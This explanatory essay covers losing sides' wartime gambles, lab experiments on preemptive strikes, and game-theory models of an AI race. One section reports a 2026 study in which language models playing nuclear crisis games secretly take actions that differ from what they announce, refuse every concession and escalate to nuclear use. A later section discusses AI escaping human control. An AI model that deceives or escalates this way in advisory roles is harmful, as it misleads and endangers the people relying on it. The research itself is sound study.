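Germany gambled on an offensive in the spring of 1918. Russia had left the war, so Ludendorff could move dozens of divisions to France and briefly outnumber the Allies there. He expected that advantage to disappear as the Americans arrived. Like a declining state in the theory of preventive war, Germany attacked while its chances were best. Prince Max of Baden, who became chancellor that autumn, recalled asking Ludendorff what would happen if the attack failed and being told that Germany would then have to perish.

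The Allies expected an attack but did not know exactly where the main attack would come. German troops advanced up to 65 kilometres in the first offensive, but they never separated the British from the French or captured a vital railway junction. Gay calls it Germany's second roll of the dice and says it used up the army's best troops. By late September the generals were telling the Kaiser the war was lost.

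Many Allied planners had expected to fight on into 1919, so the offensive may well have shortened the war. Ludendorff's chance of success was perhaps low but not negligible, and at the height of the crisis British commanders discussed retreating to the Channel ports. The decision is hard to defend because Germany had an alternative. It controlled large areas in the east and might have offered to give up Belgium in return for a compromise in the west. Nobody can be sure the Allies would have agreed, but Germany's bargaining position was much stronger in March than in October.

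By December 1944 Germany had far less to bargain with. Allied armies had reached its western border, Soviet forces were in Poland and the Allies were demanding unconditional surrender. Hitler ordered an attack through the Ardennes, a hilly and thinly defended part of the front, to capture the port of Antwerp and split the British and American armies. He hoped this would break up the alliance. His senior commanders in the west thought their forces were too weak for the plan and proposed a smaller attack to trap the American forces around Aachen. Hitler refused, because a limited success would not have changed the outcome of the war.

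The smaller attack had the better average result, while the larger one had a wider spread of outcomes. With w near zero in the earlier inequality, and surrender terms that could hardly become harsher, even a tiny q could favour the larger attack if its losses were ignored. Those losses included tens of thousands of soldiers on each side, but they mattered little to a leader who did not expect to survive defeat.

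The attack surprised the Allies, although they had noticed some of the preparations. Many intelligence officers assumed that the experienced field marshal commanding in the west would save his reserves to defend against the next Allied advance. A desperate gamble can be hard to predict because a sensible opponent would not try it. The German advance stopped short of the river Meuse, well over 100 kilometres from Antwerp. It delayed the Allies by some weeks. Germany lost perhaps 80,000 to 100,000 men, along with tanks and fuel that it no longer had when the Red Army attacked in January.

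### The bomb built by the winning side

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that late capabilities tempt the losing side. The United States was winning when it finished the bomb, and it dropped two on Japan, which was already close to defeat.

The American atomic bomb project began out of fear that Germany might build such a bomb, a danger refugee physicists warned President Franklin Roosevelt about in 1939. In 1941 a British scientific committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943. Roosevelt backed a much larger effort that October, when German armies were approaching Moscow and the United States was not yet in the war. Nobody could say with confidence which side was ahead. The first test took place in July 1945, about a year and a half later than the British committee had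 hoped.

This history partly supports the premise. Britain, whose scientists did much of the early work, had been in danger of losing, and the Americans feared falling behind Germany. But the project grew fastest after 1942, as the Allies began to win the war.

Much of the rest of the explanation is that the United States could afford the bomb without giving up other ways of winning. The bomb cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of what the country spent on the war. Under the earlier condition, building was worthwhile if q × (1 − w) > k. If the cost (k) was 0.01 and the Allies already had an 80% chance of winning (w), the project was worthwhile as insurance once its chance of success (q) passed 5%. The case was stronger if Germany might get a bomb first.

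Germany would have had to take the same resources from armies that were already short of them. In 1942 its leaders concluded that an atomic bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the research small. Neufeld says in the museum interview that the German programme never came remotely close to building one. Germany was about to start losing when it rejected the most decisive weapon of the war, partly because the bomb would take too long to build. It later spent heavily on a missile that was much less decisive but closer to completion.

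In 1943 Norwegian commandos and then American bombers attacked a plant in Norway that made heavy water, a material for nuclear reactors. The Allies wanted to stop a German bomb and did not know that it was nowhere near completion. The attacks resemble the false alarms in the worked example, though they did the Allies little harm because the Allies were already at war.

By the end of 1944 captured documents had shown that Germany had no prospect of building a bomb, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered, yet the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos when he learned that there was no German bomb to fear, but almost everyone else stayed. Although the original reason for the project was gone, most of the money had been spent and Japan was still fighting. As with the half-finished project in the earlier example, finishing cost far less than starting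 from scratch would have. Historians still dispute how much the two bombs contributed to Japan's surrender, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week.

Nobody attacked the American bomb project while it was unfinished. Germany and Japan knew little about it and could not have bombed its main plants, which were deep inside the United States. The Soviet Union learned a great deal from its spies, but it was an ally and needed American help. It responded with its own project rather than a preventive war, and tested a bomb in 1949. The American bomb thus helped start an arms race.

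### Losing sides that settled

Germany made all four of the gambles by a losing or endangered side in these wars. Ludendorff supported the submarine campaign and directed the offensives of 1918. Hitler, who had fought in the First World War, approved both the V-2 and the Ardennes attack. These cases are too closely related to show what losing sides do in general.

These cases are also famous. Goemans and Fey acknowledge that they deliberately picked a case in which a gamble arguably changed history, and that one case can't replace a test across many wars. Suppose 10 of 100 losing sides gamble and 90 settle. If historians write at length about nine of the gambles and nine of the settlements, a reader will think that losing sides gamble half the time, when only 10% do.

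Studies of how wars end give some idea of how much is missing. Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) finds that half of all wars between states last no more than about four months, and that 72% end within a year. Few losing sides in such wars have time to build anything new. Austria's decision to make peace in 1866 and Finland's in 1940 are both far less well known than the V-2. Austria made peace within weeks of losing one great battle to Prussia, accepting that Prussia would dominate Germany. Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory in March 1940 to end its war with the Soviet Union.

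The wars that Weisiger classes as long and intense, which last long enough for a late capability to matter, make up 10% of the total but account for 86% of battle deaths. A late capability could therefore matter in few wars and still affect a large share of the people killed in war.

Most wars between states end without total military victory, as Leventoğlu and Slantchev pointed out. That suggests settlement is common, but it does not mean that gambling is rare, because a side can gamble and then settle. Germany did this in 1918, when it asked for an armistice after its offensives had failed. Also, in some of the wars that ended without total victory, neither side was clearly losing.

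A new weapon's effect on the length of a war is also hard to isolate because the war may be long for other reasons. Weisiger argues that the longest and deadliest wars come from commitment problems, including cases in which one side decides that the enemy's leaders can never be trusted and must be removed. In such a war, the losing leaders have time to gamble and little reason to settle. If they also build a new weapon, it may seem to have prolonged the war even though they would have fought on without it. This is probably true of the V-2, since Hitler showed no willingness to surrender with or without it.

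A fairer test would compare losing governments that took an available gamble with those that refused one. Refusals are harder to find because unbuilt weapons leave few records. Germany's 1942 decision not to pursue an atomic bomb is well documented mainly because the United States went on to build one.

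## Experiments on gambling and striking first

Weightlifters publicly announce the weight they will try before each attempt, so, unlike in war, cautious choices are as easy to see as bold ones. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used these announcements to test whether competitors take more risk as they fall behind. Their data cover 3,763 athletes and 41,550 attempts at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006.

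### Weightlifters just outside the medals

Each lifter gets three attempts at each of two lifts, and the best successful attempt at each counts towards the final score. After a failure, the lifter can repeat the weight or raise it, but can't lower it. Announcing a heavier weight is riskier because the lift adds more to the score if it succeeds but is more likely to fail. Strong lifters tend to announce heavy weights and rank near the top, so Genakos and Pagliero compared each athlete's choices at different moments in the same competition.

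Lifters in sixth place announced weights at least 1.8 kilograms heavier than they would have in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. A simpler statistical method halves that figure but gives the same pattern. Below sixth place, lifters became more cautious again, and those below seventeenth were no bolder than the leader.

The prizes help explain this. Medallists get most of the money and attention, and among neighbouring ranks, boldness differed most between first and second place and between third and fourth. A leader can't gain from a change in rank, while a lifter in fourth place can win a medal and has little to lose. Lifters also announced 1.2 kilograms more than usual when the rival ahead was close and the rival behind was far away, and 1.2 kilograms less in the opposite case. This is roughly what the theory of choosing variance predicts.

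A successful lift moved an athlete in twentieth place up by 3.7 places on average, far short of a medal. To win a medal, that athlete would have had to try a weight with almost no chance of success. A late capability, by contrast, would win the whole contest from any position. The caution of the lowest-ranked lifters is therefore weak evidence that a nearly beaten government would refuse a decisive gamble, though such a government might well see little point in a minor one.

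Whether the extra weight is worth attempting depends on what the lifter would lose by failing. Genakos and Pagliero estimate that each additional kilogram cuts the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points. Suppose a lifter on the last attempt has a 40% chance of lifting 155 kilograms, and so a 37.6% chance of lifting 157. If the lifter has not yet succeeded, a failure scores nothing, and the heavier weight lowers the average result from 62 kilograms to 59. A lifter who has already lifted 150 kilograms keeps that score after a failure, and the heavier weight raises the average improvement from 2 kilograms to 2.6. Similarly, a failed project does less harm to a side that used spare resources for it.

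Genakos and Pagliero did not test whether bolder lifters finished higher. The answer can't be inferred from success rates, because rank also affected performance. At the same weight, athletes were at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first, while the extra 1.8 kilograms lowered their chances by only about two points. Pressure seems to have hurt the leaders' performance. Success rates were also about 13 points lower at the most prestigious competitions, and about 14 points lower when many rivals had similar scores. In a summary for the World Economic Forum (2017), Genakos warned that tournaments can encourage excessive risk and lower average performance.

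### Striking out of fear

Laboratory experiments have also tested the decision to attack first. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed a game to test whether fear alone can cause an attack. Two strangers each receive 1,500 yen and have a minute in which either can press a button. If neither presses it, both keep their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press.

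Nobody can make money by attacking a peaceful opponent in this game, yet almost half the participants pressed the attack button when both players had one. When only one player in each pair had a working button, and so had nothing to fear from the other, just one of 26 pressed it. Spite therefore can't explain much of the difference.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a later replication, tested 176 Japanese students with smaller stakes. Each started with 1,000 yen and lost 500 if attacked. Of the students, 19.3% attacked. The experimenters had divided them into two groups by their taste in paintings, and the students attacked members of their own group exactly as often as members of the other.

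Ellsberg's critical risk, the chance of being attacked above which striking is the better choice, helps explain the drop. If two players who both press are equally likely to be first, the critical risk is 18% in the original game and 33% in the replication. So many people attacked in the original game that attacking was the better choice for someone who cared only about money, whereas attackers in the replication lost money on average. The two studies used different students and time limits, so the comparison is loose, but the change is in the direction the theory predicts.

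Strength can also make a side more likely to strike. In an experiment by Mifune, Hizen and Kamijo, the attack rate was highest when a group of three faced one person. They had expected high rates against groups, whether the attacker was a group or an individual. One explanation they discuss is that the groups wrongly expected a lone opponent to attack out of fear. A leading side could likewise wrongly expect a frightened rival to attack.

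In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), pairs of players earned money over many rounds, and either player could "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim lost all earnings so far, earned much less afterwards and could not strike back. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game and found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it. Up to 80% of players struck in some conditions, although mutual trust could considerably reduce hostility.

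*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) added weapons to this game and tested it on 228 students in Australia. In each of twelve rounds, players could buy a rocket for A$1. A strike cost A$1.50 and succeeded only if the attacker had more rockets. If the players had the same number, a strike ruined both, and if the attacker had fewer, it ruined only the attacker. The instructions called the rockets "tokens" and did not mention war.

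| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 29 | 44.8% |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 29 | 10.3% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% |
| Half-rocket lead, with profitable trade | 26 | 26.9% |

Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer, whereas low visibility led to war in the worked example. The hidden weapon in that example was an unfinished project. The rockets already worked, so a player who couldn't count them risked attacking an equal or stronger opponent. Secrecy about a finished deterrent can therefore keep the peace, even if it is dangerous while the weapon is still being developed. Secrecy did not save money, as players spent about A$7 to A$8 each on rockets in both versions.

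A half-rocket lead was dangerous because one purchase could reverse it. Of the 21 strikes in that version, 15 came when the players were only half a rocket apart. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. In four pairs, the player who started ahead neither struck nor bought a rocket in the first round, and the other player overtook them and struck. Trade sharply reduced strikes, perhaps because it gave both players something to lose, but it did not reduce spending on rockets.

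### Striking before the odds change

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested the commitment problem behind preventive attacks with a game in which players repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. Fearon's theory predicts that when power is shifting, the two sides cooperate less if they expect to deal with each other for longer, because the declining side has more to protect by fighting now. Tingley's results supported this prediction, although people usually cooperate more when they expect a longer relationship.

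In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the theory more directly with 470 students in China. Two players divide ten tokens today and ten more tomorrow. The trailing player makes an offer each day, and the leading player accepts it or fights for all twenty. Fighting costs each player five tokens. The leading player would win with probability 0.8 today but only 0.3 tomorrow.

Fighting today is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the leading player. The trailing player can offer only ten today, so a leading player who cares only about the average payoff should always fight, as in Slantchev's two-period example. If the leading player's chance of winning today is 0.7 instead, fighting is worth nine tokens, and an offer of nine should prevent a fight. The table shows this test and five other variations.

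| Version of the game | Value of fighting today | Prediction | Leading player fought today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift in power | 9 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding promise about tomorrow | 11 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of chat first | 11 | War | 28.9% |
| Same opponent for 20 rounds | 11 | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 1 | 15 | War | 71.8% |
| Fighting costs 9 | 7 | Peace | 26.8% |

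The theory correctly predicts what makes war more likely but is poor at predicting how often it happens. Players often avoided a war that should have been certain and fought wars they didn't need to fight. When fighting cost nine tokens and the trailing player offered all ten, leading players fought only 7.8% of the time. Part of the reason is that 11 tokens is only slightly more than ten, and a cautious player may prefer a certain ten.

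Binding promises helped less than the theory predicts, partly because players used them badly. A trailing player had to promise at least 11 tokens in total to match the value of fighting, but 42% of offers were lower. Leading players rejected about 60% of those low offers, compared with 32% of the others.

Chat between the players reduced war more than a binding promise did, even though nothing said in the chat was enforceable. Abbink and colleagues found that players often used it to agree on an equal division, either five tokens each day or ten today and none tomorrow. Without chat, the trailing player's announced plan for tomorrow did not affect the leading player's decision. Chat may have worked by helping players agree on what was fair.

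Playing repeatedly against the same opponent also reduced war. These students played the same short contest twenty times and could build a reputation, whereas Tingley made the shifting contest itself likely to last longer. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. A real leading side may get only one chance to stop its rival.

The typical student in these sessions earned about US$10, and nobody's life or career depended on the result. The experiments also leave out the gamble, since power shifts automatically in one game and rockets always work in the other. They are better evidence about the leading side's temptation to attack than about whether a trailing side would risk building a costly weapon that might fail.

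### Language models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used AI models instead of people to test how a trailing player behaves when time is running out. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but gave the models only descriptions. The game also had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent an accident. Only the player who had the accident was informed of it.

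Nine games had no stated deadline, and twelve did. GPT-5.2's behavior differed most between the two kinds of game. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline, equivalent to nuclear posturing, and 900 with one, between a threat of strategic nuclear strikes and a final warning. It won none of its four games against the other models without a deadline and six of its eight games with one.

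| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The win counts exclude games that models played against themselves. The percentages include those games and are consistent with 14 appearances per model, so 14% means two cases and 7% means one.

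The often-repeated figure of 95% is harder to interpret. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives it as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, but also quotes Payne giving it as the share with tactical nuclear use. Both could be true, since 20 of 21 games is 95% and a game counts as nuclear use if either side strikes. The figures for each model are lower because they count one side at a time.

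Some of the late attacks look like the gambles of a losing side. In one twelve-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns before choosing a large nuclear attack on Gemini, which had predicted only a conventional one. GPT-5.2 described the risk of one such escalation as "high but rational under existential stakes" (quoted in Payne, 2026, *Shall we play a game?*).

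These attacks did not require years of building, so the games are better evidence about last-resort threats and sudden gambles with existing weapons than about long projects.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. In Powell's account of crisis stability, the option of backing down can prevent a first strike, but not if neither side is willing to use it.

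Payne suggests that training may have made the models unwilling to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design may also have contributed, because every game ended with a winner and a loser, whereas a real government can often lose part of what it wants and keep the rest. The scenarios also supplied some of the motives Payne looked for. In one about a rising power, Claude was told that the opportunity might not come again, and cited this as its reason to act at once.

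The deadline result has a similar problem. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, and did not run the same scenario with and without one. He acknowledges that he therefore can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The sample is also small, but if GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, all six would have landed in the eight deadline games about 3% of the time. Pure luck is therefore unlikely, though the scenarios rather than the deadlines could explain the pattern.

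The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars by raising a less extreme choice to the maximum. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these wars as deliberate, but the main text and Payne's later summary attribute them to accidents. GPT-5.2 won both games, so the rule may have contributed to two of its six deadline wins, although the attacks GPT-5.2 intended might have won anyway. Gemini's only full nuclear war was deliberate.

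Payne's tournament had no human players, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation. It is therefore risky to use a model's choices to predict what a government would do, though those choices matter more directly if governments take advice from such models.

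Newer models have since replaced all three. Payne and a colleague had found similar contrasts between older models from the same companies in an earlier study of almost 32,000 decisions in repeated games of cooperation and betrayal. OpenAI's models were cooperative even when opponents exploited them, Google's were ruthless and Anthropic's were flexible. Some of these differences may last from one generation to the next, but the earlier study did not test the sudden change under a deadline. To test that, researchers would need to run each crisis many times on current models, changing only the deadline.

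## Which side gambles in a race to advanced AI

Advanced AI has several properties of a late capability. It is expensive, nobody knows when it will arrive or whether it will work as its builders intend, and some governments and companies expect it to decide the rivalry between the United States and China. Most game theory on this race concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

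In other ways AI fits the pattern less well. In the worked example, only the trailing side wanted the capability, because the leading side expected to win without it. In AI, the leading side wants it too, and leads largely because it is closer to having it. Both sides are already building it, so the trailing side can gamble only on how it builds, usually by taking less care. Safety testing takes time and computing power, so a developer that skips some of it may finish sooner.

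A failed gamble may also hurt both sides equally, because an AI system that escaped human control could harm a careful rival as much as the side that built it. In the worked example, the danger of a project deterred its builder only to the extent that the builder expected to suffer from an accident.

Progress is also fast and fairly continuous. Developers release better models every few months, and these earn money and help with research long before anyone reaches AGI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires a sudden gain that defeats existing deterrents, which may never happen. If it doesn't, losing the race matters less and neither side has much reason to gamble. Most of the games below assume that the winner gains a great deal.

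### How far behind the trailing side is

In late 2026, American companies had the strongest publicly available models, and the best Chinese models were some months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on 3 December. Kimi's weights, the numbers that make up the model, are free to download. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity for open-weight models like Kimi. Neither estimate includes unreleased models.

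The gap in computing power looks wider. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate compares only two sites, but Epoch's explanation, that Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, applies to China as a whole.

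A lead could compound if better AI speeds up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up that October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), though by late November DeepMind's chief was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

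This evidence all comes from the leading side. Its lead compounds only if AI speeds up its research more than China's. The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. If progress becomes twice as fast, a side three months behind is as far behind in ability as a side six months behind was before.

Copying has the opposite effect. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances by doing its own research and copying the leader's methods. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would have less and less to copy as the gap closed, and would need 12 months to catch up. Gan took the six and 12 months from a published scenario and calculated the 81% from them, so the figures illustrate the argument rather than measure China's dependence on American research.

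The follower's catch-up time in this model depends heavily on computing power. If both sides had equal computing power, the follower would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months. A leader that relies on a small lead in AI models therefore has much less time to be careful if it doesn't also have a large lead in chips.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

The basic model of this race is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. The team with the highest score wins, where

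score = capability − safety.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − enmity if a rival wins safely. Enmity ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leading team is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 1. If the leading team chose full safety, the trailing team could win by setting its own safety just below 0.8. The leading team would then cut its safety to get back in front. The cuts stop only when the leading team's safety has fallen to

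gap ÷ enmity = 0.2,

which means an 80% chance of disaster. The trailing team could then win only by going below zero, which is impossible. With enmity of 0.5, the leading team's safety would be 0.4. With a gap as large as the enmity, it would not have to cut safety at all.

The leading team takes the risk here because of what the trailing team might otherwise do. The numbers are extreme because each unit of safety a team gains reduces its capability by one unit. Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams and greater enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

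They also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds a more mixed effect. States that learn about their rivals' capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or close together and compete harder. In the two-team example, a known gap of 0.8 leads to a 20% chance of disaster and a known gap of 0.1 to a 90% chance. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

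Visibility therefore works differently here than in the worked example, where it helped the leading side catch a secret project and so discouraged the trailing side from starting one. When both sides are already building, visibility may instead show the trailing side that it could take the lead by being slightly less cautious.

### When the leading side pauses and the trailing side races

In Armstrong's model, a disaster is no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows it to be much worse, and replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. A side that races and wins has a safety level s of 0.85, meaning its superintelligence has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A side that pauses has an s of 1. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers, which give widely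 varying estimates.

Each side's expected payoff is

chance of winning × [own s − (1 − own s) × C] + chance of losing × [rival's s × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's s) × C].

C is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner.

If both sides make the same choice, the leading side wins with probability

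1 / (1 + e^(−gap/σ)),

where σ measures uncertainty. With a gap of 0.2 and σ of 0.1, this is 88%, which leaves the trailing side with 12%. If only the trailing side races, its odds, meaning its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, are multiplied by

e^((1 − s)/σ) = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5.

That raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

Each side has two thresholds for C, one for a rival that pauses and one for a rival that races. Let R be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a side does better to pause too when

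C > W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × R − 1.

If the rival races, a side does better to pause when

C > sW/(1 − s) × (e^((1 − s)/σ) − 1) × R − 1.

With W = 1 and the other numbers as above, the thresholds are:

| | Pauses if its rival pauses, when C is above | Pauses if its rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Leading side | −0.38 | 1.35 |
| Trailing side | 3.56 | 16.4 |

The negative threshold means the leading side always pauses if its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. Both sides race if the loss from a catastrophe is less than 1.35 times the value of the prize, and both pause if it is more than 3.56 times. In between, the leading side pauses and the trailing side races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

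Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is twice the value of the prize. If the leading side pauses, the trailing side gets 0.12 from pausing and 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2) = 0.21 from racing, so it races. The leading side then gets 0.51 from staying paused and 0.45 from joining the race, so it stays paused. Pausing cuts its chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but it also cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to under 6%.

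This is an almost pure example of a losing side's gamble. The trailing side would probably lose otherwise, so it accepts a worse result if it wins, and the leading side's caution gives it a chance to win.

Subversion is sensitive to the numbers, however. At this level of uncertainty, it requires the leading side to have at least a 79% chance of winning. With the worked example's 80%, it happens only if the loss from a catastrophe is between 2.95 and 3.14 times the value of the prize. It also disappears from the original case if racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%. The model assumes that cutting safety further increases speed, so the trailing side would win 73% of the time against a paused rival. The leading side would no longer tolerate that, and for values of C between 1.79 and 4.31, there are two stable outcomes, one where both sides race and one where both pause.

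When the two sides are level, both outcomes are stable for any C between about 1.6 and 8.9. Roussel and colleagues call this case Trust, because each side would pause if it could count on the other to do the same. Pausing is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, both sides in the original example pause once C is above 2.19.

So does more uncertainty. If σ is 0.2, both sides pause above 1.57. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one side always wins, so σ measures how unpredictable the winner is. The formula would need another term to represent a project that might never work.

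In the model, the trailing side also never gives up. With a gap of 0.5, it has a 0.7% chance of winning, and racing raises that to 2.9%. It still races at C = 2, because the only downside to racing in the model is the added risk. A further penalty of just 0.01 for racing would deter it. A real trailing side may behave more like the lowest-ranked weightlifters, who had too little chance of a medal to take extra risks for one.

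Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite opinion polls, open letters and safety summits since 2023. In the Subversion case, however, the trailing side's own estimate of C matters most, and polls of Americans are weak evidence of what China's leaders believe. If the leading side puts C at 5 and the trailing side puts it at 1, the leading side pauses alone. If the leading side puts C at 1 and the trailing side puts it at 5, there are two stable outcomes, one where both sides pause and one where both race. An agreement is therefore at least possible when the trailing side is the more worried one.

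### When the size of the catastrophe doesn't matter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper revised in May 2026, argues that a greater shared catastrophe does nothing to slow the race. The first side to deploy AGI pays an investment cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both sides suffer a loss D. When the winner takes everything, the two sides' payoffs are:

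- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The term with D is the same in both, so it cancels. A side prefers to deploy first whenever πV > I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose V is 1, π is 0.85, I is 0.1 and D is 10, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the prize is good. Deploying is then worth 0.85 − 1.5 − 0.1 = −0.75. Letting the rival deploy is worth −1.5, so each side deploys even though it expects to lose. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region." Here it covers every D above 5. The region grows with D because a larger D lowers the expected payoff from deploying without making either side less willing to deploy.

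*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Tan's cancellation depends on the rival deploying if this side doesn't. Let a be the probability that it would. If neither side deploys, neither gains or loses anything, so waiting is worth −0.15aD, and deploying is better only if

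D < 5 / (1 − a).

If the rival is certain to deploy, a side will deploy too, however large the possible catastrophe. If the rival has a 90% chance of deploying, the side holds back once the loss from a catastrophe would be more than 50 times the value of the prize. At a 50% chance, the threshold falls to ten times. An extinction-level catastrophe could easily exceed both thresholds, so even a small chance that the rival will hold back can be enough to deter a side from deploying.

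The cancellation also requires both sides' systems to be equally safe. Tan finds that a side that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, equal to D times the difference in safety. Both sides may believe their own system is the safer one. But a trailing side that is cutting corners has to compare a 15% risk from its own system with a smaller risk from a careful leader's. If the leader's system would certainly be safe, the trailing side should rush only if D is below 5. That is much closer to Roussel's finding that the trailing side races only when the loss from a catastrophe is less than 3.56 times the value of the prize.

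Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both sides are far from AGI but destabilise it near the end. A trailing side that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unfinished system to avoid losing everything. Sharing the prize would weaken this motive, but the loser's share has to be large. Under Tan's formula, with the numbers above and D = 10, the loser would need to get 48% of the prize for both sides to wait as long as would be best for them jointly.

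### Two games from RAND

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equally matched countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x. If either accelerates, the added risk lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

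Accelerating against a careful rival pays if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

If A = 1, B = 0 and x = 0.2, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3. If c is below 0.3, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If c is above 0.3, both can stay at the normal pace, but both will accelerate if each expects the other to.

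A 15% risk of losing twice the value of the prize in a catastrophe is an expected loss of 0.3 times that value. This threshold is close to the one in Roussel's model, where evenly matched rivals can both pause once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 1.6 times the value of the prize.

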